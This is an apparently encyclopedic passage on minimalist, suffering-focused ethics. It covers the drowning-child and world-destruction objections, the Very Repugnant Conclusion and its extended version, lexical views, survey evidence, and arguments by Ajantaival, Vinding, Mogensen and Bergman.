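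Those who count only experience also have a partial answer. Vinding wrote that a minimalist axiology is compatible with moral rights and duties to protect others. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will wrongs her even if she ends up healthier, so a murdered child can be wronged whether or not death lowers the child's wellbeing. This answer restores the status Mathers thought the children would lose, but it does not restore the judgment that their deaths were bad for them.

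Finally, Vinding argued that rival views are no better. A classical utilitarian must also say that drowning is better for a child whose remaining life would contain slightly more suffering than happiness. In a harsher example, a passerby can rescue someone from suffering so extreme that the person would give anything to make it stop, and the person would then live an untroubled life. Without the rescue, the torment continues and is followed by a vast amount of bliss. If there is enough bliss, the classical utilitarian must prefer to leave the person in torment.

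This example is as repugnant as any the critics proposed, but it requires an extraordinary amount of later bliss. The verdict about the drowning child applies to almost everyone, because almost every future contains more pain than a painless death would.

### What minimalists should do

In practice, Ajantaival and Vinding would both save the child. Ajantaival says that, on views like his that focus mainly on severe suffering, extending a life is good if its total effects prevent more torture-level suffering than they cause. Even if a life would cause more than it prevents, killing would damage norms of nonviolence that prevent a great deal of suffering, so he recommends treating nonviolence as "pragmatically absolute".

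He gives similar reasons for not trying to bring about an empty world. A violent attempt would almost certainly fail, and would make enemies of people whose help minimalists need to prevent the worst futures. He compares such an attempt to a small group trying to shut down all factory farms by force. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again, or another civilization could spread more suffering through space than humans would have.

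This rests on the view, which Ajantaival takes from an anonymous FAQ on negative utilitarianism, that a decent future is much closer in value to no future than to a terrible one. For example, suppose no future has a value of 0, a decent future −1 and a terrible one −1,000. If there is a 99 percent chance of a decent future and a 1 percent chance of a terrible one, the expected value is about −11. An attempt to end the world might have a 1 percent chance of success and, if it fails, raise the chance of a terrible future to 1.1 percent. That would lower the expected value to about −11.9, so a minimalist should oppose the attempt.

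With the same numbers, however, the attempt would improve the expected outcome if its chance of success were above about 8 percent. Real attempts would have a much lower chance, and a failed one could do far more damage than the example assumes. But the case against destroying the world rests on estimates like these, not on any intrinsic value of the world's happiness.

Other consequentialist views face a similar objection. Simon Knutsson, in *The World Destruction Argument* (2021), argues that a traditional utilitarian would have to kill everyone if replacing them with happier beings would increase total well-being. He concludes that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. Ajantaival adds that, on offsetting views, even a hellish human extinction would be better than human expansion into space if an alien civilization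 then used the same resources to produce enough happiness.

Knutsson's argument does not fully answer Chappell, whose worry was about misuse. The negative utilitarian only needs to destroy humanity, whereas the utilitarian also needs to replace it. Ajantaival replied that offsetting views can inspire violence too, for example against people whose political or religious values seem to stand in the way of greater happiness. He cited Karl Popper's warning about utopians who justify present misery by future bliss. Ajantaival is right that people can misuse either kind of view, but neither he nor Chappell offered evidence about which is more dangerous.

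In *Varieties of Minimalist Moral Views Against Absurd Acts* (2023), Ajantaival argued that minimalists need not rely on consequences alone to reject absurd acts such as murder, leaving people to drown, and sabotaging healthcare. A minimalist who believes in virtue will not do these things because a kind and honest person would not, and one who believes in duties may hold that everyone has an inviolable right to autonomy. People who had to agree on rules for living together would want safety and trust. Someone guided by an ethics of care would respond to others' own goals, which are seldom just to suffer less. Even a consequentialist could count murder as bad in itself, or follow general rules because judging each case separately tends to go wrong.

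The commenter who read these as forms of negative utilitarianism argued that each has a darker version. A person who thinks life consists only of degrees of suffering might regard killing as mercy, and see no breach of "do no harm" in painlessly killing a homeless woman in her sleep. He might think he was following the golden rule, since he would welcome a swift death himself. A society of such people might agree on a mass suicide, and a carer might decide that others most need an end to their pain. The commenter thought that anyone who had rejected ordinary utilitarianism for the negative kind would have the same reasons to revise these other commitments, and that not doing so showed a lack of moral curiosity.

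Ajantaival replied that he had in mind independent moral reasons. If virtues and duties were defined by their effects on suffering, he said, they would be only rules of thumb for negative utilitarians.

This works better for some of his examples than for others. "Do no harm" gives little protection if harm means making someone's experiences worse, because a painless killing does not do that. A right to autonomy does protect the sleeping woman, who has not agreed to die, and such a right is compatible with the claim that there are no positive goods. The commenter showed that minimalists could reinterpret the other commitments, but did not show that they have to.

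But Ajantaival's consequentialism does not allow for an independent right of this kind. In his view, the woman is protected because general rules against killing are valuable and because breaking them would cause suffering.

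## The defense of trade-offs between happiness and suffering

When critics say that minimalism favors death or an empty world, Ajantaival and Vinding often reply that offsetting views have worse implications. Ajantaival's main example is the Very Repugnant Conclusion (VRC), which Christoph Fehige discussed in 1998 and Gustaf Arrhenius treated formally in 2003.

One hypothetical world has 1,000 people with excellent lives, each worth +100, for a total value of 100,000. A second world has 1,000 people in lifelong torment, at −100 each, and many others whose lives are barely good, at +0.01 each. The second world's total is higher once it has more than 20 million barely good lives, because together they add more than 200,000 to the −100,000 from the lives in torment. Anyone who ranks worlds by adding up welfare must then prefer the world with the torment.

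The VRC is a harsher version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. In Parfit's version, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The VRC adds tormented lives to the larger population. All minimalists reject it because, on their view, the barely good lives add nothing that could make up for the torment. Ajantaival presented this as an advantage in his November 2021 essay, and the longest exchange in the comments was about whether he was right.

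### Tiny benefits or the trade itself

The critic who rejected Ajantaival's relational account of goods also thought the VRC was poor evidence against trading suffering for happiness. In the critic's view, people are repelled by the "nickel and diming", in which trivial benefits to vast numbers of people together outweigh something important.

The critic compared two trades. The first gives up a million great lives for a million terrible ones plus a quadrillion great ones. The second gives up a thousand great lives for a thousand terrible ones plus an unimaginably large number of barely good ones. The critic expected the first trade to fit common sense better, even though it creates a thousand times as many terrible lives.

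Ajantaival agreed that more people would find the first trade plausible, but said that this was what worried him. He had once been drawn to classical utilitarianism, until the idea of making up for some people's suffering with isolated goods for others troubled him too much. Another participant objected to the trade itself rather than to the tiny benefits. This person found the VRC "still horrible and borderline unacceptable" even if intensely happy lives replaced the barely good ones, and would gladly accept Parfit's version if nobody in it suffered.

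Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, seems to test the trade-off between happiness and suffering without involving tiny benefits. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who walk away. But Mogensen (2022) argues in *The weight of suffering* that these readers may be objecting to the use of an innocent child as a means to other people's happiness. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's joy no longer depending on her misery, he does not find it obvious that the joy must be given up to save her. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says that this change does not alter his intuition about a similar case.

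The critic also gave a counterexample to minimalism, which Carl Shulman had raised as well. It compares the same 1,000 tormented lives, worth −100,000 in total, with a population of blissful people who each feel a single pinprick, worth −0.001. Minimalists give the bliss no weight, so if they add up bads in the ordinary way, they must prefer the torment once there are more than 100 million blissful people.

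A minimalist can avoid this result by adopting a lexical view, on which no number of pinpricks is as bad as torment. The critic expected Ajantaival to do so, but pointed out that defenders of happiness can make a similar change. They can give trivial goods and bads a lower priority, or adopt a "critical level" and count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is well above zero. The critic thought it would be inconsistent for Ajantaival to use lexical priorities to protect minimalism while attacking only the simplest version of the rival view.

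Ajantaival replied that two theories can have the same formal structure without being equally plausible. He thought a threshold for suffering need not be arbitrary, since it could mark the point where a person can no longer consent to what they are feeling. He expected most people to find it easier to believe that some harms are beyond compensation than that some goods could make up for any amount of harm. He had never heard anyone defend the second claim, and asked for examples of symmetric lexical views to compare with his own.

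Mogensen describes a theory close to what Ajantaival was asking for, citing work by Erik Carlson (2007) and Jacob Nebel (2022). Lexical total utilitarianism assigns each life two numbers, one for what is deeply important and one for minor goods and bads. In the theory's simplest form, the second number matters only when the totals of the first are equal. Let an excellent life be (1, 0), a tormented life (−1, 0) and a barely good life (0, 0.01). The 1,000 excellent lives add up to (1,000, 0). The VRC's other world has a first total of −1,000 however many barely good lives it contains, so it is always worse under this theory.

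This theory also avoids the pinprick result, because a blissful life with a pinprick is still an excellent life. It allows enough excellent lives to outweigh torment, but it doesn't imply that any good outweighs unlimited torment, a claim Ajantaival thought nobody defended. Its drawback is that one excellent life would justify creating any number of lives that are slightly not worth living.

Michael St. Jules thought the critic was mostly right that tiny benefits cause the repugnance and that offsetting views can be repaired. But he argued that minimalists can reject the VRC without repairs, and that repairs such as critical levels and thresholds tend to look arbitrary. He concluded that someone who dislikes both the VRC and the repairs should think better of minimalism and worse of classical utilitarianism, though classical utilitarianism might still be the best view overall. When the critic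 answered that ordinary addition also gives minimalists the pinprick problem, St. Jules called this fair.

St. Jules and the critic disagreed about whether anything like the VRC could happen. St. Jules thought it might, if vast numbers of minds about as simple as an insect's were the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The critic doubted this, arguing that if a happy human life counts as 10 and future beings could reach 1,000, it would be surprising if the most efficient level were below 1.

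Ajantaival added that the pinprick choice is much less likely to arise than a decision about whether to settle space when doing so would create both vast happiness and vast suffering. The critic answered that philosophers judge these theories by what they imply in principle, and that nobody defends the view that only average welfare matters by saying we will never have the chance to raise the average by adding miserable people.

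### The Extended Very Repugnant Conclusion

In October 2022, Ajantaival published the comparison of similar views he had promised. He was responding to a 2018 working paper by Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears about theories on which only welfare matters. They claimed that no leading theory avoids the VRC, that no other theory in the literature avoids an extended version (the XVRC), and that the XVRC is just as repugnant. They concluded that repugnant implications are "an inevitable feature of any plausible axiology".

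In the XVRC, the tiny benefits can go to people who already exist. Under a theory with a critical level of 1, adding a life at +0.01 makes the world worse, but a gain of 0.01 for an existing person still makes it better. If more than 20 million existing people each gain that much along with the addition of 1,000 tormented lives, the theory implies that this outcome is better than adding 1,000 excellent lives.

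The definition assumes that some lives have positive value, so strictly it does not apply to minimalists. Ajantaival constructed versions that do apply to them, and credited St. Jules with pointing these out. One is the trade he later described to a reader of his book, in which new lives of agony spare enough people a mild discomfort. He then paired minimalist views with offsetting views that add up value in the same way.

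| How the views add up value | What the minimalist must accept | What the matching offsetting view must also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Archimedean | Adding many terrible lives to reduce the suffering of enough people very slightly | Adding many terrible lives to make enough blissful people slightly happier |
| Lexical, with a sharp threshold | Adding any number of barely bearable pains to have fewer unbearable ones | Adding many lives with unbearable suffering to turn an ordinary good into a higher good in enough existing lives |
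| Lexical, with a gradual threshold | Adding any amount of clearly bearable suffering to have less that is clearly unbearable | Adding many lives with unbearable suffering to give enough existing people one higher good each |

Ajantaival argues that in each row, the offsetting view has all the implications of the minimalist view as well as its own. A classical utilitarian also thinks that a tiny relief for enough people can justify creating terrible lives. Offsetting views have a further problem, because the people who receive the tiny benefits could have rollercoaster lives, full of agony that bliss slightly outweighs. Ajantaival therefore concludes that minimalist implications are less repugnant whichever way one adds up value.

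But the pinprick objection doesn't fit this pattern, because a classical utilitarian would choose the blissful people over the tormented ones. Ajantaival's list does include the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which he says both kinds of view imply. It holds that a population in agony is better than a large enough population whose lives are slightly below zero. For a classical utilitarian, however, a life slightly below zero contains a little more suffering than happiness, while for a minimalist it could be a life of bliss with one pinprick. The two theories share the conclusion only if one describes the lives by their scores alone.

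Lexical minimalists avoid the pinprick case but have a similar problem. They must prefer a world where everyone's suffering is barely bearable to a world of bliss where one person suffers unbearably for a moment. A view that gives happiness enough weight can reject this ranking.

### Whether it is bad to leave happy lives uncreated

Ajantaival can reply that the only additional problem with these choices is the loss of happy lives, which he does not count. He lists three sources of repugnance: causing unbearable suffering to produce pleasures that relieve nobody's burden, rollercoaster lives, and accepting unbearable suffering for trivial changes. He considers a fourth, the failure to create happy isolated lives, but concludes that it is not repugnant in itself.

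Here too, he thinks people who disagree have probably not imagined the lives in isolation. They may, for example, want to live in a world with inspiring lives. His 2021 essay also quotes the argument that failing to create a happy person has no victim.

Budolfson and Spears do count the loss of the excellent lives, since part of what they find repugnant is choosing many terrible lives over many wonderful ones. One way to test who is right is to remove each element of the VRC in turn. Without the excellent lives, the choice is between an empty world and a world with 1,000 tormented lives and more than 10 million barely good ones. Many people would still object to creating the second world, which supports Ajantaival's view that the torment matters a great deal.

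Without the torment, Parfit's original conclusion remains. Parfit said that the people in his large population "never suffer", so none of Ajantaival's three sources is present. Yet many philosophers still find the conclusion repugnant, and the obvious explanation is that it gives up the excellent lives. Ajantaival notes that readers seldom imagine barely good lives as completely untroubled, so some may be reacting to suffering that Parfit ruled out. But he would need evidence that this explains the whole reaction.

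The first source of repugnance Ajantaival identifies also depends partly on minimalism. Someone who believes a stranger's joy is good in itself may agree that such joy cannot justify torture, but won't think it frivolous merely because it relieves nobody's burden. The critic had similarly complained in 2021 that some of Ajantaival's defenses restated minimalism by counting tiny reductions in misery but not tiny increases in happiness.

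Ajantaival had answered that ordinary intuitions would favor spreading suffering more evenly over "expanding hell to help the best-off". He also argued that repeating the lexical minimalist's trade would lead to less and less suffering, whereas repeating the symmetric trade would lead to more and more. This is true of unbearable suffering, but each of the minimalist's trades can add any number of bearable pains.

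### Survey evidence

Ajantaival cited two surveys in the 2021 thread to show that common intuitions might support his view. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked more than 14,000 people what a future civilization should ideally aim for. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular answer by a large margin, ahead of "maximizing positive experiences". Ajantaival added that most of those who chose it were probably not suffering at the time.

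But people can give suffering priority and still think happiness is good. A patient who wants her surgeon to treat her pain first may also care about being able to dance again. The question did not cover whether enough happiness could make up for suffering, or whether a happy life is better than no life.

The second survey bears more directly on the dispute. It was a small study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, and asked people about trading suffering for happiness in their own lives. More than 40 percent said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of additional happy years. If they meant this literally, they reject the idea that happiness can offset extreme suffering, at least in their own lives.

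They may also have been unable to imagine a million happy years, or have thought only about the minute. Since the extra years would go to someone who already exists, the answers are little evidence about creating new people. A person who refuses the minute of agony might still accept a headache for one more happy year, but a minimalist who considered only that person's experience would reject that trade. Ajantaival said that his evidence did not "tip the scales all the way" toward minimalism.

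### Suffering that nothing can offset

An argument in Mogensen's paper, which was not a response to Ajantaival, gives some support to the 40 percent who refused. Mogensen shows that a few plausible assumptions imply that some lives are so terrible that no number of good lives could make up for adding even one such life.

The first assumption is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly not worth living. If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 of these slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

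The second assumption is that adding any number of good lives to the world makes it worse if one also adds enough slightly bad lives. Since one tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, adding it along with the good lives must also make the world worse. The argument also assumes that one can compare any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

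Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Denying that all populations are comparable does little to avoid this. It still leaves a weaker conclusion, that once there are enough tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, no number of good lives can make up for them. Ten billion is tiny compared with one estimate of the expected future population, 10 billion billion billion.

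The remaining options are to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion or to reject the second assumption, as lexical total utilitarians do. The second assumption also affects how we judge the actual world. A cod can produce a million or more young, almost all of which die early, and their brief lives may be slightly not worth living. If enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, such animals could make the world bad overall, however well humans live.

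Someone can accept Mogensen's conclusion and still believe that happiness is good in itself. The argument therefore supports Ajantaival's view that extreme suffering cannot be offset, but not his claim that nothing has independent positive value.

Aaron Bergman defended a position of this kind in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued first that utilitarians are not committed to offsetting, because adding up welfare does not require putting every experience on a single number line. One could compare worlds by their number of instances of catastrophic suffering, and use their balance of ordinary happiness and suffering only to break ties. This resembles lexical total utilitarianism, except that nothing good can cancel an instance of catastrophic suffering.

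Bergman's second claim was that some suffering is beyond compensation. He asked readers to imagine living through everyone's experiences, with perfect knowledge of what each would feel like, and being offered 70 years of the worst possible torture followed by any amount of happiness. He would refuse the offer. He thought the happiness needed to compensate for suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches a threshold, beyond which no amount of happiness is enough.

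Richard Chappell objected that, on this view, one being's suffering could make the whole history of the universe bad regardless of what happened to anyone else. He called such implications "extremely incredible". Bergman accepted this implication, and pointed out that a classical utilitarian must also call that history bad if one being suffers enough to outweigh everyone's happiness. Chappell replied that for a classical utilitarian the verdict always depends on how much good happens to others.

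Bergman was more troubled by cases near the threshold. A commenter called EJT compared suffering that happiness can barely offset with suffering that is very slightly worse. On Bergman's view, one must avoid the slightly worse suffering even if accepting it would prevent an enormous number of early deaths.

Another commenter, Bruce, described 70 years of torture followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the alternative, the torture would be one hour shorter, but all of these humans and pigs would then suffer just below the threshold. Bergman's view seemed to favor the alternative, which Bruce considered an extreme form of the VRC. Bergman admitted that these cases had made him noticeably less confident in his second claim, though he had not given it up.

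The same objection applies to a lexical minimalist with a sharp threshold, who also has to choose the shorter torture. Ajantaival's gradual threshold avoids ranking two nearly identical pains so differently, but the difficulty remains. A series of pains can run from agony to a mild ache, each slightly milder than the one before. If enough of each pain were always worse than any given number of the one before it, enough mild aches would be worse than agony. Anyone who denies this conclusion must either deny that all pains can be ranked consistently or accept that, somewhere in the series, a certain number of pains is at least as bad as any number of slightly milder ones.
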